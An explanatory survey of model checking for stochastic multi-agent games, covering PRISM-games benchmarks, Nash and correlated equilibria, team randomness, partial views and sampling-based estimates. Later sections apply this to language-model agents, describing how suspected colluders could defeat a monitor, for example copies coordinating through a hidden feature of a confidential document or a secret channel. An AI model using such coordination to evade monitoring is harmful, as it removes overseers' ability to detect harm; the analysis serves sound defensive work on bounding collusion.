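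This agreement is the closest that any of the security, drone and user cases comes to a check against a running system. However, the person who confirmed it for GrepS co-wrote the paper, although he took no part in the analysis. The researchers don't report a trial in which the company changed its service and more users then finished.

Such a trial would be important because the records show how users reacted to the company's old behaviour. If the company adopts the game's strategy, users may react differently, and the learned probabilities would no longer apply. The researchers also warn that a strategy may rely on actions that appear only rarely in the records.

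A learned model can also go out of date. The bank changed its process in July 2016, so the researchers learned separate games for the periods before and after. They used more than 5,000 visits for each, but one game has 95 states and the other has 131.

Records also omit what customers do elsewhere, such as calling a friend or visiting a competitor. *Exploring Automated Customer Journey Analysis with User Journey Games* starts instead from analysts' descriptions of customer journeys, which can include steps that no single system records.

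### How cases come to be published

None of the 87 titles and short descriptions mentions a language-model agent or a comparison with a running system. Four mention other forms of machine learning, including reinforcement learning for warehouse robots and games that combine neural networks with ordinary rules. These counts would not include a field trial described only in the body of a paper.

They would also miss work that isn't on the list. In PRISM-games' *Case Studies*, the developers call their selection of published examples non-exhaustive and offer to add other researchers' work. A study is therefore more likely to appear if the developers come across it or its authors contact them.

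A stronger selection effect occurs before publication. Researchers who want to use a model checker look for a problem that suits it, as the microgrid protocol did. If the state space turns out to be too large, they can simplify the problem until it fits, which may still lead to a paper, or give up, which rarely does. Nobody has counted the failures, so the list can't show how often an attempt succeeds.

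Deshpande and colleagues used average rates in their model instead of following every packet, which would have been feasible only for very small networks. They also limited runs to 15 rounds and gave each player only a few settings. The need to keep the model small affected their choice of payoff too. They considered one based on the percentage of legitimate packets lost, but left it for later because it needed counters that would have greatly increased the number of states.

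Published cases show that model checkers can solve some kinds of problem. For example, they can solve a two-player game with a single goal and under a million states in a few minutes on an ordinary computer. But published cases are a poor guide to problems that someone else has chosen, such as a group of AI agents already in use, because the owner of such a problem can't swap it for an easier one.

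A model that correctly predicted a real system's behaviour would be worth advertising, so selection should make field tests look more common than they are. None of the 87 descriptions mentions one, which suggests that such tests are rare.

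## Robots crossing a grid at the same time

*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses two robots crossing the same room as one of eight case studies for version 3.0 of PRISM-games. The robots move at the same time, so neither can see what the other does before choosing its own move. In the microgrid and name-server attack examples, players decide one after another.

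The robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each has to reach the corner where the other started. In each step, a robot heads for its goal horizontally, vertically or diagonally. With probability 0.25, an obstacle diverts it into a neighbouring direction. For example, a robot heading north-west goes north or west instead, each with probability 0.125. The robots crash if they end up in the same square.

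A state records both robots' positions. A grid of side 4 has 16 squares, but a robot can never return to its starting corner, so after the first step each robot has 15 possible squares. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 states, plus the starting state. The same calculation for side 24 gives 330,626 states, which matches the published figure.

That larger grid has 23 million transitions, or about 70 per state, compared with about three per state in the seven-household microgrid. The robots have up to 3 × 3 = 9 joint choices in each state, each with up to nine outcomes.

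### A table for every state

In a turn-based game, the program updates a state's value by taking the highest or lowest among the values of one player's actions. In a concurrent game, it has to build a table with a row for each action of one player and a column for each action of the other.

Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a narrow door. Each can go through or wait. The table gives each robot's chance of finishing its task, with robot 1's chance first.

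| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.8 |
| Robot 1 waits | 0.8, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

For a zero-sum property, robot 2 tries only to keep robot 1 from finishing, so only the first number in each cell matters. If robot 1 always goes, robot 2 goes too and they crash. If robot 1 always waits, robot 2 waits as well, and robot 1 finishes with probability 0.6. Robot 1 can do better by choosing at random. Let x be its probability of going and v the chance of finishing that it can guarantee. The program looks for the largest v that satisfies two conditions:

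0 × x + 0.8 × (1 − x) ≥ v (robot 2 goes)

1 × x + 0.6 × (1 − x) ≥ v (robot 2 waits)

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added up. The solution is x = 1/6 and v = 2/3. In a larger table, each extra action for robot 1 adds an unknown and each extra action for robot 2 adds a condition. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

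The program records 2/3 as the state's new value and moves to the next state. In the following round, it refills the tables from the new values, using the same weighted averages as in a turn-based game. The result is again exact for properties with a step limit and generally approximate for others.

A turn-based model would produce a different result at the door. Robot 1 could guarantee only 0.6 if robot 2 saw robot 1's choice first, but 0.8 if robot 1 saw robot 2's choice first.

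Kwiatkowska and colleagues found similar differences in their case studies. In the stock-market game, an investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 over three months if the players take turns, and about 4.33 if they choose at the same time. Another case involves three service providers that warn each other about users who don't pay. In the concurrent model, a user can send several requests at once and obtain more services without paying before the warnings arrive. This was impossible in the older, turn-based model, where each request had to finish before the next could begin.

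### The search for an equilibrium

The zero-sum calculation treats robot 2 as willing to give up its own task in order to stop robot 1. If both robots simply want to arrive, a Nash equilibrium may describe them better. The formula for the grid is

⟨⟨rbt1 : rbt2⟩⟩ max=? ( P[ ¬crash U goal1 ] + P[ ¬crash U goal2 ] )

Each robot's goal is to maximise its own probability of arriving without a crash. The program looks for the equilibrium with the highest sum of the two probabilities. It also requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every state of the game, including states that the robots would never reach by following these strategies.

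To find the equilibria in one table, the program considers which actions each player uses with positive probability. This set of actions is the strategy's support. At the door, each robot has three possible supports: only going, only waiting, or a mixture. That makes nine pairs of supports, and three of them contain an equilibrium:

- Robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, for a total of 1.8.
- Robot 1 waits and robot 2 goes, also for a total of 1.8.
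- Each robot goes with probability 1/3. Going and waiting are then both worth 2/3 to each robot, for a total of 4/3.

The program uses an SMT solver for the search, a general tool for finding numbers that satisfy a logical combination of conditions. The main condition is that each player uses only actions that are best replies to the other's strategy. When the solver finds an equilibrium, the program rules out that pair of supports and runs the search again. When no more equilibria are left to find, it picks the one with the highest total. If several are tied, it picks the best one for player 1, so here robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits.

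With n actions per player, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs of supports. Three directions per robot give a manageable 49 pairs, but 16 actions per player give over 4.2 billion. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed the solving of single tables, a randomly generated table took 0.4 seconds with eight actions per player, 46 seconds with 12 and about 40 minutes with 16. Another table with 12 actions per player had 523,251 equilibria and took an hour and 45 minutes. A model checker may have to solve a table for every state in every round.

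To reduce the work, the program discards actions that are always worse than some other action. It also stops using tables once one player's result is settled, for example because that player has reached its goal. From then on it solves an MDP in which both players act to benefit the one whose result is still open.

The second shortcut means that a player with nothing left to gain helps the other. In an example from PRISM-games, two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy for two transmissions and needs both to succeed. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.9 if one user transmits alone, and with probability 0.75 if both do. In the equilibrium that the program finds, user 1 stays silent until user 2 has either succeeded twice or can no longer do so, and then user 2 stays silent. Each user succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas transmitting together would give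 them 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. If user 2's first attempt fails, it still has energy for one more transmission. The calculation assumes that user 2 won't use it to interfere with user 1, even though user 2 would lose nothing by doing so.

The method also excludes some games in which players can stall. Suppose two players take turns deciding whether to stop. Whoever stops gets 1/4 and the other gets 3/4, so each wants the other to stop. In value iteration, the computed values alternate between these two outcomes forever. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore require, for properties without a step limit, that every player's result is eventually settled with probability 1, whatever the players do. The robots meet this requirement because they keep moving. For agents that can wait indefinitely, the modeller would have to add a deadline or some other rule that ends the game.

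### What the robots gain, and on what condition

Without a time limit, the two kinds of property give clearly different results on the grid. The table shows the probability that robot 1 reaches its goal without a crash.

| Side of grid | Robot 2 is hostile | Both robots play the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

In the equilibrium, the robots have time to go around each other, so on any grid of side 4 or more, both are certain to arrive. The grid itself therefore does not force them to crash.

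The zero-sum figures hold whatever robot 2 does, but the probability of 1 requires robot 2 to follow its own equilibrium strategy. If robot 2 worked against robot 1 on the grid of side 5, no strategy could guarantee robot 1 a probability above 0.9116, and robot 1's equilibrium strategy might guarantee less. Kwiatkowska and colleagues don't report how much less, but a user could find out by fixing that strategy and computing the lowest probability robot 2 can force in the resulting MDP.

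Even if both robots want to arrive, they need to choose the same equilibrium. At the door, "robot 1 goes first" and "robot 2 goes first" are equally good, but if each robot follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they crash. The grid and most of the other case studies also have equilibria in which the players' results are swapped. One operator who installs both strategies avoids this problem, but two companies that compute their strategies separately would have to agree on a rule for choosing among equilibria.

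Time pressure makes the equilibrium less attractive. On a grid of side 3, robots that have only two steps must take the diagonal, which takes both through the centre. The table uses the benchmark's rules to give each robot's chance of arriving in time, depending on whether its first move is along the diagonal or along an edge.

| | Robot 2: diagonal | Robot 2: edge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: diagonal | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.49, 0.02 |
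| Robot 1: edge | 0.02, 0.49 | 0.08, 0.08 |

Each robot does better on the diagonal whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it. They then crash in the centre with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and their chances of arriving add up to only 0.28. If one robot gave way, the total would be 0.52, but the program wouldn't return this solution because that robot would do better by switching to the diagonal. The "highest total" in the formula is the highest among equilibria, so an operator who controls both robots can sometimes do better. Here, the equilibrium also gives robot 1 no more than it could guarantee against a hostile robot 2.

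Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that when the deadline is slightly longer and the grid's side length is odd, one robot takes the diagonal and the other takes a longer route. If both took the diagonal or both went around, either could improve its chances by switching. One robot therefore has a better chance than the other, although their tasks are identical.

An equilibrium also depends on what the players want. In their 2022 overview, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of three cars at a crossroads. A car scores 5 for getting through safely and −5 for giving way, but all three score −10 if they all give way. Car 2 is in the way of both others and scores −1,000 if it causes a crash. In the best equilibrium, car 2 gives way and the others drive on. If car 2's driver is reckless and rates a crash between all three at −4.5, slightly better than giving way, the best equilibrium is for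 car 2 to drive on and the others to give way. A modeller who assumed a normal driver would compute strategies that send the other two cars into a crash.

A true equilibrium formula means only that some equilibrium reaches the required total, and others may fall short. In one of the examples from 2020, a player and a coalition of two others score 6 and 9 if they hunt together. If they each hunt alone, they score 2 and 4, and this is also an equilibrium because neither side gains by cooperating unless the other does. The formula for a total of at least 15 is therefore true, even though the players may end up with a total of 6.

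Finally, a Nash equilibrium means only that no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In these formulas a player can be a whole coalition, but the modeller has to choose its members in advance. The result doesn't cover agents from different coalitions that change their strategies together.

### How large a game the program could solve

Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran their experiments on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 16 GB of memory. The table gives the solution times for four questions about the robots. The first two concern arriving safely within a number of steps equal to the length of the grid's side. The other two concern the lowest expected number of steps, with no deadline.

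| Side | States | Deadline, zero-sum | Deadline, equilibrium | Expected steps, zero-sum | Expected steps, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 226 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 8 | 3,970 | 1.4 s | 1.5 s | 4.5 s | 11 s |
| 12 | 20,450 | 7 s | 12 s | 25 s | 3.8 min |
| 16 | 65,026 | 41 s | 57 s | 1.7 min | 55 min |
| 24 | 330,626 | 3.9 min | 29 min | 13 min | Not reported |

Building the largest of these models took about another minute. The times in the last column grow fastest. From side 12 to side 16, they increase fourteenfold, while the number of states roughly triples. At side 16, the program needed 28 rounds and took about 1.8 milliseconds per state in each round. The zero-sum version took about 0.03 milliseconds, so finding the best equilibrium took roughly 60 times as long as solving a linear program, even with only three actions per robot.

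Giving only one of the two robots a deadline is harder still, because the program has to add a step counter to the state. On the 8-by-8 grid, a deadline of 16 steps increased the number of states from 3,970 to 67,525, and the program took 59 minutes to find a solution.

The largest model in the main set of benchmarks has 3,334,681 states and almost 18 million transitions. It models three users sending packets under ALOHA, a protocol for sharing a channel. After a failed attempt, a user must wait a random number of time slots and has nothing to decide. The average number of choices per state rounds to 1.00 for each side, so nearly all the tables have a single cell. The program took 69 minutes to find the shortest expected sending time that two of the users could guarantee, and 47 minutes to find the corresponding equilibrium.

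Kwiatkowska and colleagues estimate how large a model the program can check in two hours when players have a choice in almost every state. For a zero-sum property, the limit is in the hundreds of thousands of states, and for an equilibrium it is about a tenth of that. The game with the three service providers fits this estimate. It has 714,849 states and up to 16 × 8 joint choices, and its zero-sum property took an hour and 53 minutes to check.

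But the estimate is only a rough guide. The robots' equilibrium with a deadline took just 29 minutes on 330,626 states. In another game, two phones decide how strongly to transmit before their batteries run out. With a step counter, this game has 3.8 million states, more than the ALOHA model, but the program found an equilibrium in 22 minutes. Each phone has at most two actions and the calculation took only 20 rounds, which suggests that the number of actions and rounds can matter more than the number of states.

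### Later improvements

The 2020 figures were already an improvement on those in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018), where computing the equilibrium with a deadline took about 90 minutes on a grid of side 25. In 2020, a grid of side 24 took 29 minutes on the same kind of computer. Most of the gain came from a faster SMT solver and from changes to the modelling language that removed unnecessary states.

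Researchers have since extended the method to more kinds of equilibrium. PRISM-games can now handle more than two coalitions with separate goals, but it must then check larger combinations of supports instead of pairs. Each check is no longer a linear problem, because the payoff of an action depends on products of several other players' probabilities.

The program can also compute correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal suggests an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring the suggestion. A traffic light is an example. Finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff requires only a linear program. For two players with 16 actions each, the formula given by Kwiatkowska and colleagues produces a program with 256 unknowns and 737 conditions, which replaces a search through 4.2 billion pairs of supports.

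A signal can also make an equilibrium fairer. At the crossroads, in the Nash equilibrium with the smallest differences between the three cars' scores, the cars almost always give way and each scores between −9 and −10. With a signal that lets through either car 2 or the other two cars, with probability 1/2 each, every car's expected score is 0. But someone has to provide the signal, and every player has to receive it.

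None of these additions greatly increases the number of states the program can handle. In 2022, PRISM-games still stored every state of a concurrent game separately, although it could use compressed storage for turn-based games. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) reran the 2020 benchmarks with probabilities known only to lie within a range. It solved equilibrium properties within two hours for models with up to 0.4 million states and 1.3 million transitions.

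### Two kinds of growth

Adding agents to a concurrent game increases both the number of states and the number of joint actions. If each agent can be in ten states of its own, n agents have 10ⁿ joint states. The number of joint actions determines the size of each table. The table below assumes that each agent has four actions.

| Agents | Joint states | Joint actions in each state |
|---|---|---|
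| 2 | 100 | 16 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 1,048,576 |

Seven such agents have more joint states than any game in the 2020 benchmarks. With ten, storing one eight-byte number for each state would take 80 GB, five times the memory of the computer used for the benchmarks. Likewise, adding a third robot to the grid of side 24 would increase the number of states from 330,626 to about 190 million. Some models have far fewer states because many combinations can't occur, or because the agents are identical and the modeller only needs to count how many are in each state.

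More memory wouldn't solve the problem of joint actions. The program treats a coalition as a single player, so a coalition of ten agents with four actions each has 1,048,576 rows in its table. For a zero-sum property, the program would have to solve a linear program with over a million unknowns for each state in each round. Treating a coalition as one player also assumes that its members can coordinate their random choices, which is often unrealistic for separate agents.

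Searching for an equilibrium by going through supports would be infeasible, because a player with 1,048,576 actions has 2^1,048,576 − 1 possible supports, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Computing a correlated equilibrium avoids this search, but the linear program has one unknown for each joint action of all the players, so ten agents again lead to over a million unknowns.

The number of agents matters less if few of them have a choice at the same time. The game with the service providers has seven players, but the user's side has only 2.6 choices per state on average and the providers have about two. A modeller can also let the agents choose one after another, which keeps the tables small but adds intermediate states. The later agents can then react to the earlier choices unless the model hides them.

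## Teammates who choose separately and see only part of the state

PRISM-games represents a coalition as a single player. That player can correlate its members' random choices without the opponent finding out, and it sees the whole state when it chooses for each member. Separate agents often can't do either.

Correlated random choices matter only in concurrent games. In a turn-based game such as the microgrid, the coalition has an optimal strategy that makes no random choices, so its members can agree on it in advance. Seeing the full state matters in both kinds of game.

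### The value of a shared coin

Suppose two teammates each pick 0 or 1 while an opponent guesses which bit they will pick. The team wins if the two bits agree and the guess is wrong.

If both teammates can see a coin toss that is hidden from the opponent, they can both pick the result. The opponent then guesses wrong half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/2. The team can't guarantee more, because the opponent can always guess by tossing its own coin.

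Without a shared coin, the first teammate picks 1 with probability p and the second independently picks 1 with probability q. The team wins with probability pq if the opponent guesses 0 and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the opponent guesses 1. The product of these winning probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the smaller winning probability is at most 1/4. An opponent who knows p and q can therefore limit the team's chance of winning to at most 1/4. The teammates can guarantee a 1/4 chance by each tossing a fair coin.

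The value of this game depends on which side commits to a strategy first, unlike in a zero-sum game between two single players. If the opponent had to commit first, the teammates could both pick the bit it guesses less often and win with probability at least 1/2, without randomizing. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies an equivalent game and assumes the pessimistic order, in which the team commits first.

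They also add a third teammate, so all three bits have to agree.

| Secret randomness the three teammates share | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125 |
| One source, shared by two of them | 0.25 |
| A separate source for each pair | 0.278 |
| One source, shared by all three | 0.5 |

If each pair of teammates has a separate random source, each pair draws a secret number between 0 and 1, and each teammate sees two of the three numbers. In the best strategy, a teammate picks 1 if both numbers are at least 0.347, and 0 otherwise. All three pick 1 if all three numbers are at least 0.347, which has probability 0.653³, or about 0.278. All three pick 0 if at least two of the numbers are below 0.347, which is equally likely.

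### Games with many states

*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to games in which a team tries to reach a goal over many steps. In its main example, two robots push an object towards the left or right side of a sliding door, while an adversary decides which side is open. If both push towards the open side, the object gets through. If both push towards the closed side, they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

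With a shared coin, the robots never break the object and get it through with probability 1/2 in each step, so they almost surely succeed eventually. With separate fair coins, each step has a 1/4 chance of success, a 1/4 chance of another try and a 1/2 chance of breaking the object. The chance v of eventual success satisfies v = 1/4 + v/4, so v = 1/3. No other way of choosing independently guarantees a higher chance of success.

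In the general model, every player sees the current state. The teammates agree on their strategies beforehand, and the opponent knows these strategies but not the results of the teammates' private coin tosses. Treating several opponents as one makes no difference here, because once the team's strategies are fixed, the opponents face an MDP, where they have a best reply without random choices.

The assumption of shared randomness is easy to overlook. Brice and colleagues found that two older logics define strategies as if each coalition member chose independently, while the proofs about these logics treat the coalition as one player.

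If a team can exceed a given probability of success, it can do so with memoryless strategies. A program can therefore check whether the team can exceed that probability by testing whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. This takes memory polynomial in the size of the game. But the problem is NP-hard, even with three states and two teammates, so a fast algorithm for all cases is unlikely.

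The proof uses the problem of finding k points in a network that are all linked to one another. Two teammates claim that such a group exists and number its points from 1 to k. In each round, each teammate names a number and the point that has it, and the opponent chooses two numbers to check. If the teammates named those numbers, they win if their answers fit the claim and lose otherwise. If they named different numbers, they play another round. They can win with probability 1 if the group exists and at most 3/4 if it doesn't. A single player could always make the two answers fit each other, so the check would not show whether the group exists.

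Deciding whether the team can succeed with probability 1 is NP-complete. If the coalition is treated as one player, a program can decide this in polynomial time.

### What the assumption changed in tests

Brice and colleagues solve these games by value iteration. In every state, the program looks for the best probabilities for each teammate separately. The conditions multiply these probabilities together, so the linear programs that PRISM-games uses no longer work. One version solves each state with an SMT solver. A faster version uses an optimiser that may find only a local optimum. Its result may therefore be too low, but apart from rounding error it is never too high.

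They compared their results with those of PRISM-games on 16 small games. The table shows the team's guaranteed chance of success in five of those games.

| Game | Teammates | States | Choosing separately | Treated as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting while avoiding a pursuer | 2 | 64 | 0.296 | 0.999 |
| Meeting while avoiding a pursuer | 3 | 256 | 0.075 | 0.750 |
| Meeting while avoiding a pursuer | 3 | 1,296 | 0.173 | 0.999 |
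| Robots on a windy grid | 2 | 16 | 0.293 | 0.324 |
| Sensors avoiding a radio jammer | 2 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The differences are largest in the pursuit games, where the teammates have to choose the same meeting place without the pursuer predicting it. The two figures for three teammates choosing separately come from the fast optimiser, so the true values may be higher. In the game with the jammer, a shared coin doesn't help, because the sensors can take turns and the one sending can pick one of two channels with its own coin. Each of the two packets gets through with probability 1/2, so both do with probability 1/4.

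The fast version solved every game in about ten seconds or less. The version that relied on the SMT solver did not finish 10 of the 16 games within ten minutes, although none of them has more than 1,296 states. PRISM-games can handle hundreds of thousands of states for zero-sum properties, so dropping the one-player assumption greatly reduces the size of the games that a program can solve reliably.

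The new program also has the stopping problem described in the microgrid case. In the 64-state game, the true value with shared randomness is 1, but the program stopped at 0.990.

In seven other pursuit games, Brice and colleagues checked only whether the team could succeed with probability 1. In each game, the answer was the same with and without shared randomness.

For safety properties, such as "no hazard ever occurs", the team gains nothing from random choices if the required probability is 1. A check that treats the team as one player then gives the right answer, as long as every member sees the whole state. If the required probability is lower, for example 0.99, the problem is still open for teammates who choose separately.

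### When agents can't see the whole state

Suppose one agent reads a customer's order, which is equally likely to be for a book or a lamp, and another agent has to pack the item. A single player who sees the whole state packs the right item every time. A packer that sees neither the order nor a message about it packs the right item only half the time, even if the two agents share a coin flip.

To model this, the user specifies which states look the same to each agent. An agent's strategy must then assign the same action to any two situations the agent can't tell apart.

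Memory matters much more under this restriction. An agent that sees the whole state can often ignore the past, while an agent with a partial view may need every earlier observation to work out what the state probably is. Huang, Su and Zhang (2012) proved in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic of Incomplete Information and Synchronous Perfect Recall* that with partial views and unlimited memory, checking a probabilistic strategic logic is undecidable even for a single player, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every model.

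The proof relies on probabilistic automata, which read a string of letters and change state at random after each letter. No program can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string leads to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold.

This problem can be restated as a game. A player who sees nothing chooses letters one by one and says when the string is finished. She wins if the automaton is then in an accepting state. Because she sees nothing, her strategy is a string, so a program that could solve every such game could also solve the problem about automata.

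Without chance, a program can solve the single-player case, but the problem becomes undecidable again with several players, as Dima and Tiplea (2011) showed in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

Some models can still be checked even though the general problem is undecidable. If the property has a limit of ten steps, for example, each agent has only finitely many possible histories, so a program can in principle search all the strategies.

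### What limited memory makes possible

For games without chance, *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) describes two ways to make the problem decidable. The modeller can restrict the agents' memory or restrict who knows what, for example by having agents broadcast their information. In games with chance, restricting who knows what isn't enough, because the problem is undecidable even for one player.

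Restricting the agents' memory makes the problem solvable. An agent that can distinguish ten situations and has four actions in each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 memoryless strategies without random choices. A program can fix one such strategy for each member of the coalition, merge the opponents into one player and solve the resulting MDP. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to show that chance does not raise the problem's complexity class.

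If the agents may also choose at random, there are infinitely many memoryless strategies, so the program can't try them all. *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) showed that the problem can still be decided in at most exponential time.

Agents can also have a little memory. For games without chance, *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that the problem stays in the same complexity class as with no memory if the memory has a fixed limit. If the memory must be finite but can be any size, the problem is undecidable for three or more players.

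The kind of memory matters too. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees either blue or red, waits for an unknown time and then has to choose the same colour. An agent with one bit of memory can always do this, but one that remembers only its last k observations fails if the wait is long enough, however large k is. A language-model agent that can see only its latest messages has the same weakness, unless it keeps notes. The paper proves that checking agents with limited memory is decidable even if the probabilities are slightly uncertain, but it doesn't provide a program to do the checking.

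Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL*, did carry out such checks, for an agent that sees only part of the state, has no memory and can choose at random. The agent controls which trains may enter a tunnel, and the property requires two particular trains to get through by a deadline with probability at least 0.8. A controller without memory can meet this requirement if it chooses at random, but not if it chooses deterministically, because it would then always pick the same train.

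The researchers entered the controller's unknown probabilities into PRISM as parameters and had it search for suitable values. With four trains and a deadline of 100 time units, the search took just over eight minutes. With five trains, PRISM used up its 32 GB of memory. The method allows for several cooperating agents, but this test had only one controller.

### Which way the error goes

Modeling a coalition as a single player who sees the full state can raise its computed chance of success but never lower it, because that player can do anything the separate members could. Whether this error is harmless depends on what the user wants to know.

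In the game with two bits, the one-player result is 1/2. If the owner suspects the teammates of colluding and can tolerate a success rate of 0.6, this result is reassuring whatever information they share. But if the teammates are the owner's own agents and need a success rate of at least 0.4, it is misleading, because agents that choose separately reach only 1/4.

Other simplifications have the opposite effect.

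| Simplification | Computed chance of success | Cautious for |
|---|---|---|
| The members share secret randomness | Correct or too high | Suspected colluders |
| Every member sees the whole state | Correct or too high | Suspected colluders |
| The members have limited memory | Correct or too low | Cooperating agents |
| Value iteration from below stops early | Too low | Cooperating agents |

A user who mixes simplifications from both groups may get a number that is neither an upper nor a lower bound. To bound the harm colluders can do, the user should treat them as one all-seeing player with unlimited memory and use an algorithm that computes an upper bound. This bound may be far too pessimistic. In the 64-state pursuit game, the one-player figure was more than three times what separate teammates achieved.

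An upper bound on harm also depends on how the monitor is modeled. If the monitor is a player in the game, the model checker computes the bound for a monitor that sees the whole state and plays as well as possible. A real monitor that sees less may let through more harm than this bound allows. The user can avoid this problem by writing the existing monitor's rules into the model, including what it can see. The colluders then face an MDP, and their highest probability of causing harm is a valid upper bound if the rest of the model is accurate.

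Shared randomness gives colluders no advantage against such a fixed monitor, because an MDP has an optimal strategy without random choices. But the colluders may first have to learn the monitor's rules. Brice and colleagues give an example in which the opponent's habits are fixed but unknown to the team, and the teammates do better if they wait, observe the opponent and remember what they saw.

### Agents with separate contexts

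A language-model agent chooses its actions based on its context, which is the text it has received and produced so far. Two agents working on the same task may have very different contexts. If the owner wants to know whether they can finish the task together, each agent's strategy in the model should depend only on its own context. Messages between the agents should be modeled as actions that take time and can fail.

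For suspected colluders, the modeller can leave the contexts out and give both agents a full view of the state. The result then holds even if the agents secretly share information about the state through a channel nobody planned, as happened in a case described later, because the single player already knows anything one agent could tell the other. It doesn't cover new actions that the channel makes possible, such as running commands on another machine.

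### Copies of one network

Two copies of the same network will normally make the same choice without exchanging messages if they receive the same context and always produce their most likely answer. In the game with two bits, this helps only if the opponent can't predict the answer. A monitor that runs a third copy on the same context can predict it and win every time. *Dicey Games* includes the more general point that a source of randomness is of no use to the team if the opponent can see it.

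The copies do have a shared secret coin if their contexts contain something the monitor can't see. For example, both could pick 1 whenever a confidential document has an odd number of words. They don't need to communicate while they work, but they need to arrive at the same rule.

Partial agreement also helps. Suppose each copy picks 1 half the time, the two agree in 80% of runs, and the opponent can't predict either. Both then pick 1 in 40% of runs and both pick 0 in another 40%, so the team wins with probability 0.4. An owner could measure how often copies agree by running them in separate sessions. But the result would apply only to contexts like those tested, so 1/2 is still the safer figure if the copies might be colluding.

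Similarity is a disadvantage when a task requires different actions. At the narrow door from the previous section, one robot should go and the other should wait. A single player controlling both robots assigns the two roles. Two identical copies with identical contexts and no randomness will both go or both wait. If each independently goes with the same probability x, exactly one goes with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2. The owner can solve this by giving the copies different instructions, such as "you are robot 1" and "you are robot 2".

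## Games whose probabilities must be estimated

The programs described so far need an exact probability for every transition. The rules of a protocol may supply these probabilities, but for an obstacle, a network connection or an AI agent, someone has to estimate them from observations. A guarantee based on estimates also needs a bound on their error.

### Sampling when every agent's behaviour is fixed

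The easiest case is a game in which every agent follows a fixed strategy, because the game is then a Markov chain. Statistical model checking simulates many runs of the chain and reports the fraction in which the property holds. The user chooses an error ε and a failure chance δ, and the program simulates enough runs that this fraction is within ε of the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ.

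Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate the number of runs from an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959. In N independent runs, the chance that the observed fraction is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²). The same limit applies to the chance that it is too low by ε or more. The two chances together stay within δ if each is at most δ/2:

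e^(−2Nε²) ≤ δ/2

Taking logarithms and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of ε = 0.01 and a failure chance of δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. The size of the state space does not appear in the formula, so a model with ten billion states needs no more runs than a model with ten. The program also needs to store only the current state of each run. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, but reducing the failure chance from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number only to 29,958.

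Okamoto's inequality requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, introduced in 1934, which contains every value of the true probability reasonably compatible with the observed count. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same error and failure chance.

An error of 0.01 is too large to estimate the rate of rare failures. If a system fails once in a million runs on average, 18,445 runs will show no failure with probability 98%. At that failure rate, the probability that n runs all succeed is 0.999999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 million. So about 3 million runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. If one run fails, the total number of runs needed rises to about 4.7 million.

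Ordinary AI evaluation by repeated trials uses the same arithmetic. A tester gives an agent many tasks, counts the successes and reports the success rate with a margin of error. The tester needs no model, so an inaccurate model can't make the result wrong. But running a real agent takes much longer than simulating a small model. If each run takes a minute, 3 million runs take 5.7 years on one machine, or about two days on a thousand.

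The result of such a test applies to tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. If a tester runs each of 100 tasks 185 times, the 18,500 runs measure the agent's average success rate on those tasks to within 0.01, but they provide much less information about the next task. The tester also needs new runs if the agent or its surroundings change.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The textbook margin of error is calculated from the variation in the observed results, so it can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails in 1% of runs and a tester observes 50. With probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, every run succeeds. The results then show no variation, and the textbook 95% interval for the failure rate shrinks to the single value 0, which excludes the true rate of 1%.

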